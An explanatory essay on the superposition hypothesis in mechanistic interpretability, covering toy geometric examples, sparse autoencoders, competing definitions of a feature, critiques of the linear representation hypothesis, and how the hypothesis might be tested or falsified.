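# Objections and Alternatives to the Superposition Hypothesis

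## What does the superposition hypothesis claim?

According to the superposition hypothesis, an artificial neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internals. It would explain why individual neurons so often make little sense on their own. Researchers had speculated about this for some years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), now the usual reference, gave the hypothesis its present form and demonstrated it in very small trained networks.

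### Neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, $x$. A language model produces one such vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A vector with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space.

Many layers pass each entry separately through an activation function. The simplest common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Treating the entries separately makes the coordinate axes special, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. Elsewhere the axes are not special. The standard example is the residual stream of a transformer (the running total to which the layers of a language model add their results). One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow,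 and the network would behave identically.

A direction is any unit vector $v$ in the space, whether or not it lies along an axis. Reading an activation vector $x$ along $v$ means taking their inner product $\langle v, x\rangle$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Reading a single neuron is the special case in which $v$ lies along that neuron's axis.

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Some come close, such as the neurons in vision models that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance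 for only 5,203 of them. (The remainder presumably includes neurons with no discernible pattern at all, so this is not a count of polysemantic neurons.)

### The formula and a worked example

Written out, the hypothesis is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i, \qquad m > d.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is the feature's value on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature, but a working example is "this text is in French."

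If $m$ were no larger than $d$, all the feature directions could stand at right angles to one another, and reading $x$ along $v_i$ would return exactly $a_i$. With more features than dimensions this is impossible. For directions of length one, the readout becomes

$$\langle v_i, x\rangle = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, a_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference, the false signal that other active features cause because their directions overlap with $v_i$.

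The smallest interesting example has three features in a plane, with $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120 degrees to one another, and each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Suppose the network (or an observer) takes the inner product of $x$ with each direction and passes the results through a ReLU.

| Active features | Readouts along $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| the first, at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
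| the first and second, both at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| the first at 1, the second at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three, at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features stored in two dimensions is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. When two are active at full strength, both are read out at half their true value. If one of the two is much weaker than the other, its readout is zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as when none is active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that no decoder of any kind can tell these two cases apart.

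This is why the hypothesis relies so heavily on sparsity, the property that only a few features are active on any one input. Suppose each of the three features is active independently with probability $p$. Among inputs with at least one active feature, four in seven have two or more when $p = 0.5$, and the readout is wrong on those inputs. When $p = 0.01$, about one in a hundred do.

Sparsity also determines whether overlap reduces error at all. Shi and colleagues consider an even smaller case, in which two on-or-off features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If each feature is on with probability $p$, a ReLU readout fails only when both are on, which gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$. Storing one feature cleanly and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of $p$. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p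 = 0.01$ its error is fifty times smaller. The ReLU is essential to this result, because the best purely linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Overlap does not always destroy information in the way the all-active case suggests. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three vectors to stand for red, green and blue. A dark red, with red at one third and nothing else, lands on the same point as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds. If one allows at most two active colours, the clash goes away, and every point in the plane has exactly one recipe. So even the half-strength readouts in the second row of the table come from a vector that determines its features completely. The simple readout is at fault there, and a cleverer one would get the right values.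 (The price is that white, which needs all three colours, has no place in the scheme.)

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many more directions with little overlap. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The Welch bound states that the largest overlap among $m$ unit vectors is at least $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$. For three vectors in a plane the bound is 0.5, so no arrangement has a smaller largest overlap than the 120-degree one. For 100,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions the bound is about 0.03.

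Small overlaps still accumulate when many features are active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions are needed to recover the features despite this overlap. If at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active at once, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for one fixed linear readout to recover all of them to a given accuracy, and nearly that many are necessary. A nonlinear decoder can do this with about $k \log(m/k)$. Both numbers grow only logarithmically with $m$, so the number of possible features can be enormous if few are active at once.

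### Five claims under one name

People who speak of "the superposition hypothesis" often have a bundle of claims in mind:

1. Each feature has a fixed direction, whatever else is present.
2. The contributions of the features add up, with no extra terms for particular combinations.
3. Only a few features are active on any one input.
4. There are more features than dimensions.
5. A person can understand each feature by itself.

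The claims about direction and addition make up the linear representation hypothesis. Both can be true without superposition, since a network might have fewer features than dimensions and keep them all at right angles. Strictly, superposition is only the claim about number, and it assumes that the features are linear. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add that some decoder must be able to recover the features' values to a stated accuracy. This condition seems right, because otherwise any large set of overlapping vectors would count as superposition.

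Superposition usually helps because features are sparse, but sparsity is not part of the definition. Prieto and colleagues show that when features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, overlap between their directions can even help the readout.

The claim about human understanding is the easiest one to assume without stating it. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, treats it as a separate assumption and gives the example of a counter in a program's loop. A network might well devote a direction to such a variable, but the variable would correspond to nothing in the input or the output, and a person could make sense of it only by understanding the procedure that uses it. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to allow for features that people do not understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has discovered and chemists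 have not.

Smith also distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. Combined with superposition, the strong version means that all the network's computation consists of operations on overlapping feature directions. If people can also understand every feature, then a long enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and researchers could hope to make a model safe by checking each entry. The weak version does not support this plan, because the catalogue might omit something important that is not a direction.

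The weak version has much more evidence behind it than the strong one. Researchers have found many variables that they can read from activation vectors along a direction, and many directions along which pushing the activations changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. On these grounds, Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. This reasoning holds, because confirming many directions reveals little about whatever else the model represents. An objection can therefore refute the strong version without refuting the weak one. Shi and colleagues note that superposition among a named set of features requires only the weak version.

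### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is something that researchers observe in neurons. Superposition is one explanation of it, and the two words are not interchangeable.

Two features in a space of two neurons can each have their own axis, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each neuron now responds to both features, so anyone who inspects the neurons one at a time will find them polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, reading along the rotated $v_1$ still returns exactly $a_1$, and there are no more features than dimensions. To separate the features, an interpreter would only have to find the rotation and undo it. No rotation can make the three vectors at 120 degrees orthogonal, because rotation preserves the angles between vectors. Whether a network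 uses superposition therefore depends on the angles between its feature directions, which the responses of single neurons do not reveal.

Polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways too. Training starts from random weights, which may happen to put two features on one neuron, and the arrangement can persist even when there are neurons to spare. Or the task itself may call for mixing. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers $p$ and $q$. It does so approximately by way of the identity $4pq = (p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2$, so its neurons respond to sums and differences. To someone who varies $p$ and $q$ separately they look polysemantic, although two inputs in a two-dimensional problem leave nothing to squeeze in. (One could equally say that $p+q$ and $p-q$ were the real features all along.)

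Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in large models comes from superposition. The essay predicts that a substantial part does, and acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. In a September 2026 survey of the field, Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured the relative contributions in any trained model.

### From the hypothesis to sparse autoencoders

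If the hypothesis is true, researchers can try to infer the unknown directions $v_i$ and values $a_i$ from the activation vectors, which anyone with access to the model can record. Standard methods such as principal component analysis cannot do this, because they return at most $d$ directions, all at right angles. Interpretability researchers adopted the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can return more directions than there are dimensions. Both Prieto and colleagues and Garg and colleagues trace the use of SAEs to the idea that features are directions that add.

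An SAE is a small network that someone trains on the recorded activation vectors of a larger one. It has a dictionary of $n$ vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, its atoms, with $n$ usually many times $d$. For each activation vector $x$ it computes a non-negative coefficient $c_j$ for every atom, by a linear map followed by a ReLU, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = \sum_j c_j u_j$, usually with a constant vector added. In its basic form, training minimises

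$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

averaged over all the recorded vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total activity, which pushes most coefficients to zero, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. (Training also holds the atoms to a fixed length; otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by using long atoms and tiny coefficients.) Later designs often drop the penalty and simply cap the number of atoms that may be active at once.

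The parts of this objective closely match the claims of the hypothesis: the reconstruction is a sum of directions, there are more atoms than dimensions, and few atoms are active on each input. Training does not optimize for atoms that people can understand, so researchers check for this afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that activate an atom most strongly.

The penalty chooses between reconstructions that are equally accurate. When there are more atoms than dimensions, a given vector generally has infinitely many exact decompositions. In the colour example, the point shared by dark red and salmon equals both $\frac{1}{3}v_1$ and $v_1 + \frac{2}{3}v_2 + \frac{2}{3}v_3$. The coefficients add up to 1/3 in the first decomposition and 7/3 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, dark red. That is the right answer if the network keeps few features active at a time. If it does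 not, the objective still favours the sparser decomposition, because it has no term for how the network later uses $x$.

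## What is a feature, and does the hypothesis need an answer?

An SAE returns a list of atoms for any network it is trained on. Whether those atoms are the network's features depends on what a feature is, which researchers disagree about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task) among the things called features. It attributes this variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

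Some of the confusion comes from using "feature" for two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. If a model has a direction for French text, the direction is the vehicle and "this text is in French" is the content. Someone who talks about switching a feature off must mean the vehicle, but Garg and colleagues use "feature" for the content alone. In their framework, a feature is a function that assigns a number to every text, and it would exist even if nobody had built a language model.

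### Three definitions and three hard cases

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and found fault with each.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. But it does not distinguish "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. It also does not explain why some features seem to form reliably across models.

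Another definition counts only the properties of the input that people can understand. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) used a definition of this kind and also required that the model's activations encode the property. Definitions like these rule out anything a model has discovered and people have not, such as the unknown chemical structure mentioned earlier.

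Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They hope that a large enough model would separate what a small model mixes together in a polysemantic neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and they describe a more serious difficulty in a footnote. If features differ in importance, any given feature should get its own neuron at *some* size of network. But at every size, many other features may still be in superposition, so no single network would reveal the whole list. The definition works well for curve detectors, which researchers find in many vision models. It helps much less with features that researchers only suspect or observe in superposition, which are the ones the hypothesis is about.

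The definitions give different results in three cases. The first is the pair "dog" and "greyhound". The second is the loop counter from Smith's essay, a variable that the network uses but that corresponds to nothing in the input. The third is a variable that one can decode but that the network does not use. For example, the activations of a classifier of animal photographs might reveal the time of day, though nothing in the later layers depends on it.

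| | Any function of the input | A property people understand | What a large enough network gives a neuron to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and greyhound | Both count, as does every mixture of the two | Both count, but no rule says whether they are separate features | Depends on a network nobody has trained |
| Loop counter | Counts, because everything in a deterministic network is a function of its input | Does not count | Does not count as worded, and a larger network might not need the loop |
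| Decodable but unused | Counts | Counts, if being decodable is enough for being encoded | Probably not, unless the larger network has a use for it |

### Counting features

Testing whether a network represents more features than it has dimensions requires counting features, and counting them requires a rule for deciding when two features are different. Without that rule, whether the same activations are in superposition depends on who describes them.

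Suppose the only dogs in a two-neuron layer's inputs are greyhounds and poodles. The layer produces $(1, 0)$ for a greyhound, $(0, 1)$ for a poodle and $(0, 0)$ for anything else. The obvious description has two features at right angles and no superposition. Another, equally accurate description has three features: "dog" along $(0.5, 0.5)$, "greyhound" along $(0.5, -0.5)$ and "poodle" along $(-0.5, 0.5)$. A greyhound activates the first two, which add up to $(1, 0)$, and a poodle activates the first and third, which add up to $(0, 1)$. A linear readout followed by a ReLU recovers all three values exactly, so this description also meets the recoverability condition that Prieto and colleagues add. Three features in two dimensions is superposition by the usual definition, although the network is the same under both descriptions.

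A similar ambiguity affects the usual argument that models have an enormous number of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that large language models contain information about little-known people, and presumably about more of them than the models have neurons. This counts the people a model represents. It also counts the directions used to represent them only if each person has their own, and a model might instead identify many of them by a combination of profession, country and century.

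The strongest answer to the counting problem comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that there are $M$ directions such that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ of them, with non-negative coefficients. They also require that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, any other exact description that obeys the rule against cancellation is less economical:

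- With the same $M$ and $K$, it is the same set of directions in a different order.
- It cannot get by with a smaller $K$.
- If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

By this standard, the two-neuron layer has two features. The three-feature description needs two directions at a time instead of one, and the greyhound and poodle directions in it cancel exactly. "Dog" would then not be a feature of that layer, even if it seems natural to people.

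So the number can be well defined, which is a real advance. But the theorem assumes that such a set of directions exists. Peng and colleagues call this a postulate, and they acknowledge that one might take so strong a conclusion as evidence *against* the linear representation hypothesis. Their requirement that all combinations occur also fails for the very case at issue, since no greyhound is not a dog. For such a pair, with values $a_1$ for "dog" and $a_2$ for "greyhound", any positive number $\lambda$ gives

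$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 = (a_1 + \lambda a_2)\, v_1 + a_2\, (v_2 - \lambda v_1).$$

Both sides describe the same activation vector with the same two features active, but they use different greyhound directions. Peng and colleagues conclude that in a hierarchy one can identify when each feature is active, though not its exact direction. Theorems of this kind also single out only the most economical description of the activations, and cannot show that later layers use the activations that way.

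### Why a probe can find a feature that is not there

Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict a chosen variable. If the probe succeeds, the variable is linearly decodable. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives a simple example of why this is not enough to show that the variable is a feature.

Suppose that each input to a layer contains one coloured shape, and that the layer has sixteen neurons, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, such as red square. A probe for "red" that gives the four red neurons a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 will always be right. Yet Olah thinks this code should not be described as having a red feature. The same method works for any set of coloured shapes, including "black circles and white triangles", and there are 65,534 such sets (leaving out the empty set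 and the set of everything). If every decodable property were a feature, these sixteen neurons would count as an extreme case of superposition, even though each responds to only one coloured shape.

Garg and colleagues supply the vocabulary for what has gone wrong. They distinguish linear accessibility, which means that a linear probe can read the feature, from linear representation, which means that the feature contributes its own fixed vector to a sum. If colours and shapes were the only features and the layer represented them linearly, the activation vectors for a red square and a blue circle would have the same sum as those for a red circle and a blue square, because the same four contributions would go into both. In the sixteen-neuron layer the two sums involve different neurons. Redness is therefore accessible in this code without being a term in a sum of colours and shapes. (Whether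 real networks have features for such combinations or for their parts is a separate question.)

### Smith's arguments

The definitions so far assume that a network's knowledge comes in units. Smith's 2024 essay questions this. He argues against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, and with it the hope of a complete catalogue of features. He gives several arguments, some more damaging than others.

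A useful catalogue needs each entry to stand for one simple concept, but one can split or merge almost any concept that looks simple. "Dog" might be a concept in its own right or a summary of the breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should give greyhounds a separate direction or treat them as a variation on "dog". Smith doubts that the world has a natural division into simple concepts for a network to copy. He accepts that a direction can be clearly more monosemantic than a neuron, so his argument still allows for monosemanticity as a matter of degree. The argument also doesn't address whether directions overlap, since a network could store thousands of overlapping directions that nobody has a simple name for.

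Smith also objects to labeling atoms by the inputs that activate them most, as researchers usually do. This assumes that an atom means the same thing wherever the network uses it. Following Wittgenstein, Smith holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ from one circuit to another. In Pythia, a family of small language models, he noticed several atoms that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in the circuits for relative clauses, although the inputs that activated them most suggested a narrower role. This observation is informal, and the SAE may simply have divided the model's variables badly. Either way, a label based on inputs alone is only a guess about function, and it would be a poor guess for the loop counter.

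His third complaint is that features postpone the explanation. Saying that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature tells us something about how the model stores the result, but very little about how it arrives there. The feature might respond only to the letters of the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar, which would be much harder to explain. And if the feature is what makes the model understand Arabic, we must then explain how the *feature* understands Arabic, and so on without end. A defender can stop this regress by showing how the weights compute the feature from simpler ones, until nothing remains that needs any understanding. But then the computation provides the explanation, which a catalogue of features alone could not.

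The argument most relevant to superposition is that some knowledge may have no representation of its own. Smith takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the slogan "no computation without representation". If a chess player chose a legal move by consulting a board in the head, the player would still have to choose a legal move on that board, which is more or less the original problem. At some point a mechanism must produce legal moves without looking up a rule. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A network might move its knights correctly because of a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no feature for how knights move. Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it chooses one move over another because of a very deep search, some variable presumably records the choice, but perhaps nothing records the reasons.

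This undercuts a common argument that a vast number of features remain undiscovered. Some researchers conclude this because language models can recall many facts for which nobody has found a feature, but the conclusion follows only if a model must dedicate a direction to everything it knows. The argument from people of modest prominence depends on the same premise. The chess cases show that tacit knowledge is possible, but they don't show how common it is in language models. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code outside its network, and Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

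In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that a better title would have called the strong hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the regress was always fatal to any version in which every feature has a single meaning that people can grasp. He objects less strongly to the view that directions, whatever they mean, are a network's main internal format, but he remains sceptical of it. The review reports no new experiment, so its value as evidence depends on how convincing one finds the regress. The regress seems to be a good reason not to treat a catalogue as an explanation, but it gives little reason to doubt that directions overlap.

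### Directions and probes are different objects

"This feature is linear" would be ambiguous even if everyone agreed on the contents. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes four claims that researchers make in these words. It separates them by considering what happens when every activation vector $x$ is rewritten as $Ax + t$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $t$ is a constant vector. This change loses no information because it can be undone.

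| Version | Claim | What stands for the feature | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Changing the property shifts $x$ by a constant vector | A difference $v$ | $Av$ |
| Decoding | A weighted sum of activations predicts the property | A probe $w$ | $A^{-\top} w$ |
| Superposition | $x$ is a sum of scaled directions, usually plus a constant | Directions $v_i$ with coefficients $a_i$ | $Av_i$, with the same $a_i$ |
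| Subspace | The property occupies several dimensions, as the circle of weekdays does | A subspace | Its image under $A$ |

The symbol $A^{-\top}$ means the inverse of $A$, transposed. A probe must be multiplied by this matrix to keep producing the same outputs.

For example, suppose the direction and the probe are both $(1, 1)$, and $A$ doubles the first coordinate. The direction becomes $(2, 1)$. The probe becomes $(0.5, 1)$, because it must halve its weight on the doubled coordinate to give the same outputs as before. Their cosine similarity, the standard measure of how closely two vectors align, falls from 1 to 0.8, even though no information has been gained or lost. If $A$ had been a rotation, both vectors would have turned together and their cosine similarity would have stayed at 1.

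Yao and colleagues prove that only one general rule for turning probes into directions stays valid under every invertible change of coordinates, and it is useless because it sends every probe to zero. Researchers must therefore first choose an inner product, which is a standard for measuring lengths and angles. They often make this choice without saying so, for example when they train a probe and then add its weights to the activations to steer the model.

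Two uses of a single vector can also involve different objects. Arditi and colleagues looked for what makes a chat model refuse requests by computing the difference between its average activations on two sets of prompts. They added this vector to the activations, which depends on the vector's length, and separately removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on the line it lies on. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each result but think the combined conclusion is stronger than either result supports.

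Superposition's central claim largely survives this, because whether there are more feature directions than dimensions does not depend on the coordinates, although the angle between two particular directions does. If there are at most $d$ feature directions and none is a combination of the others, some choice of $A$ will make them all perpendicular, but no choice will if there are more than $d$.

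Interference also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, if it is defined with the right pair of vectors. The formula in the previous section used each feature's own direction to read it. Garg and colleagues instead give each feature a separate probe $w_i$, so the interference of feature $j$ in the readout of feature $i$ depends on $\langle w_i, v_j\rangle$. A change of coordinates transforms the two vectors in ways that cancel in this product, so its value stays the same. Garg and colleagues give the example of features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap. A probe can read each feature perfectly if it is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Two feature directions can therefore overlap without the features interfering, though some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

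One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in that network are simply facts about it. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that such a claim covers only that network, and that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the same geometry recurs across training runs. In some places, what the network computes does not even fix the angles. Attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors by their inner product, so in the basic design one can change the angles by stretching the keys along one direction and shrinking the queries to match, without altering any output.

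### Is a causal definition enough?

Many researchers would say that they can do their work without settling any of this. Elhage and colleagues thought it important not to commit to a definition too early, and cited Imre Lakatos's account of how mathematicians revise their definitions as they go. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a working definition of a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. The definition leaves open whether the structure is a direction or something else.

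This definition handles two of the hard cases better than the three earlier ones. It excludes the time of day in the animal classifier because changing that variable would not affect the output. It can include the loop counter once someone understands the procedure well enough to say what the variable counts and show that changing it changes the result.

The test does not help with dogs and greyhounds, because directions for both can predict and influence what the model does, and so can a direction halfway between them. It also does not clearly exclude "red" as a feature of the layer with one neuron per coloured shape. If an experimenter turned up all four neurons for red shapes, the later layers would presumably react as they do to red things, and "red" would pass both parts of the test. If redness counts as a feature because the later layers respond to it, many other sets of coloured shapes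 would count too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* itself warns that a structure which passes may be only one of many that a model associates with the concept.

A causal test is therefore enough to support the claim that a model has a direction for refusal, or the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which needs only confirmed examples. The claim of superposition also needs a rule against double counting. One option is to fix a list of variables in advance, none of which is determined by the others, and to claim superposition only for that list. "Dog" would then be left off the list for the two-neuron layer, because its value is always the sum of the other two. The alternative is to count the directions in the most economical description, as Peng and colleagues do, which requires assuming that such a description exists.

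## Can the superposition hypothesis be shown false?

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this a condition for calling an idea scientific. The condition is hard to apply because, as Pierre Duhem pointed out, nobody ever tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the instruments, and when it fails one can blame those instead. Sometimes this is the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed an unseen planet. They calculated its position and found Neptune there in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain discrepancies in Mercury's orbit, but never found one. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet.

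*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability one of four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. The other three are that the explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, and trace causes step by step. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats an older complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that interpretability researchers too often build intuitions instead of making claims that could turn out wrong. According to the paper, mechanistic work is better than most in this respect, but much of it still falls short.

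The main auxiliary assumption in testing superposition is that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) works. If the SAE gives poor results, a defender of the hypothesis can blame its size or training. Even when the results are good, some of the sparsity comes from the SAE's own objective.

### One atom for every data point

In its loosest version, the hypothesis is that activation vectors are sparse sums of directions, with no limit on the number of directions. Every network satisfies this, and so does a table of random numbers. Take any $N$ recorded vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, none of them zero, and build a dictionary with one atom for each:

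$$u_i = \frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert}, \qquad x_i = \lVert x_i \rVert\, u_i.$$

The reconstruction is perfect, exactly one atom is active on each input, and there are more atoms than dimensions whenever $N > d$. Smith's essay credits Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, with observing that very large dictionaries become uninteresting for this reason.

This dictionary also passes some stricter tests. If the vectors all have the same length and no two are equal, an inner product with a suitable threshold always identifies the right atom, so the dictionary meets the recoverability condition of Prieto and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether activations represent a property: they must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the network misrepresent the property by transplanting activations. Atom 17 passes all three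 for the property "this is input number 17", even though it explains nothing. It is active exactly when the property holds. Removing it wipes out the whole activation vector, which presumably spoils the output. Inserting it in place of another vector makes the later layers behave as if the input were number 17, at least at that position in the text.

To exclude this dictionary, we have to limit both the number of atoms in a dictionary and the number active in each vector. Suppose the data is 10 million vectors of 1,000 entries each, or 10 billion numbers. A dictionary of 100,000 atoms contains 100 million numbers, and 50 coefficients per vector add another 500 million. Not counting the record of which atoms are active, this description uses 6% as many numbers as the data. Arbitrary vectors would almost never have an exact description this short, so a network whose vectors did would have real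 structure.

Real SAEs never fit exactly, so researchers must also decide in advance how much reconstruction error to tolerate, and measure it on vectors outside the training data. One-atom-per-point dictionaries fail here because they have no atom for a new vector. They would also fail a test of stability, since dictionaries built from two halves of the data would have nothing in common. (Real SAEs agree with one another only in part.)

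Requiring atoms to have a causal effect is useful for a different reason. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites evidence that some atoms help with reconstruction but hardly affect the network's output. The coefficients of these atoms are effectively free parameters.

In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot easily adjust it to fit any new evidence. They formalise this as a local maximum of log-accuracy minus complexity. They consider SAEs falsifiable but only moderately hard to vary, because researchers tend to enlarge the dictionary or allow more active atoms without a clear justification. One remedy they discuss is to judge an SAE by its description length in bits instead of its sparsity, which gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's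 size. If the dictionary counts as part of the description, giving each data point its own atom saves nothing, because the dictionary is then as long as the data.

### What each claim predicts

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, is hard to refute because failing to find such features does not show that they don't exist. The claim that there are more features than dimensions is hard to refute for the same reason. The strong version, that *all* features are directions, is easier to refute because one important counterexample would be enough, provided that people agree on what a feature is.

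*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that "is the hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question on its own. It proposes two narrower questions: whether a given feature becomes linearly decodable at a given layer, and what happens when an experimenter intervenes on the representation there in a specified way. Both can have unfavorable answers, so they can serve as tests. But they examine one feature at a time, and the superposition hypothesis is also about how features combine and how many there are.

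| Claim | Prediction | What would count against it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a fixed direction | A direction found in some contexts also works in others | The direction changes with the context | Yes, for individual features, with mixed results |
| Contributions add up | The effect of two features together is the sum of their separate effects | An extra term for the combination | Yes, for selected cases such as "king − man + woman ≈ queen" |
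| Few features are active at once | A small number of atoms rebuilds new vectors to a stated accuracy | Good accuracy requires nearly $d$ active atoms | Mainly with SAEs, which impose sparsity |
| There are more features than dimensions | As dictionaries grow, they converge on one set of more than $d$ atoms | Atoms keep splitting or changing | Yes, but Smith knew of no convergence in 2024 |
| Overlapping features interfere | Readout errors grow with overlap and with the number of active features | Errors unrelated to either | Yes, in toy models and simulations |
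| Interference limits performance | A language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its width | Loss falls at some other rate | Yes, with supporting results |
| People can understand each feature | A label predicts when an atom is active and what it does | Directions with clear effects that nobody can label | Mostly for when atoms are active |

The prediction about convergence is the most direct test of whether there is a definite list of features. If a layer has 50,000 features, an SAE with 20,000 atoms must leave some out, and one with 100,000 has more than it needs. Somewhere between those sizes, the benefit of adding atoms should drop. Smith suggested in the comments under his essay that one might see something like a phase change as the dictionary grows, but he knew of no evidence for it, even in toy models. This failure counts against the strong version, but not decisively, because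 an SAE might split a single feature into several atoms to reduce its sparsity penalty.

The prediction about width has done better. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces it to work by Liu and colleagues and cites experiments on language models that support it. A rough argument for the prediction is that the squared overlap between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$, so doubling the width halves the typical squared interference. However, the result concerns the network as a whole and does not identify any individual feature. A different theory of why wider models perform better might also predict the same curve.

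### What the capacity theorems exclude

Interference should also limit how many features a layer can store and read. Some of these limits are useless as tests because they hold for any set of vectors. For example, Shi and colleagues list feature capacity, a measure that assigns each feature a share of the available dimensions. When three vectors are arranged at 120 degrees, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension, for a total of two. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so observing that it stays within this limit cannot confirm superposition.

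The theorems of Garg and colleagues have more content because they concern what a readout can achieve. The number of dimensions $d$ needed to recover every feature depends on whether one requires only linear representation or also linear accessibility, in which one fixed probe reads each feature. Suppose $m$ features take values between −1 and 1, and any $k$ of them may be active at once. The required $d$ is then as follows.

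| Assumption | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation, with any decoder | on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ | |
| Linear representation and linear accessibility, with error below $\epsilon$ | on the order of $k^2\log m$ | on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ |

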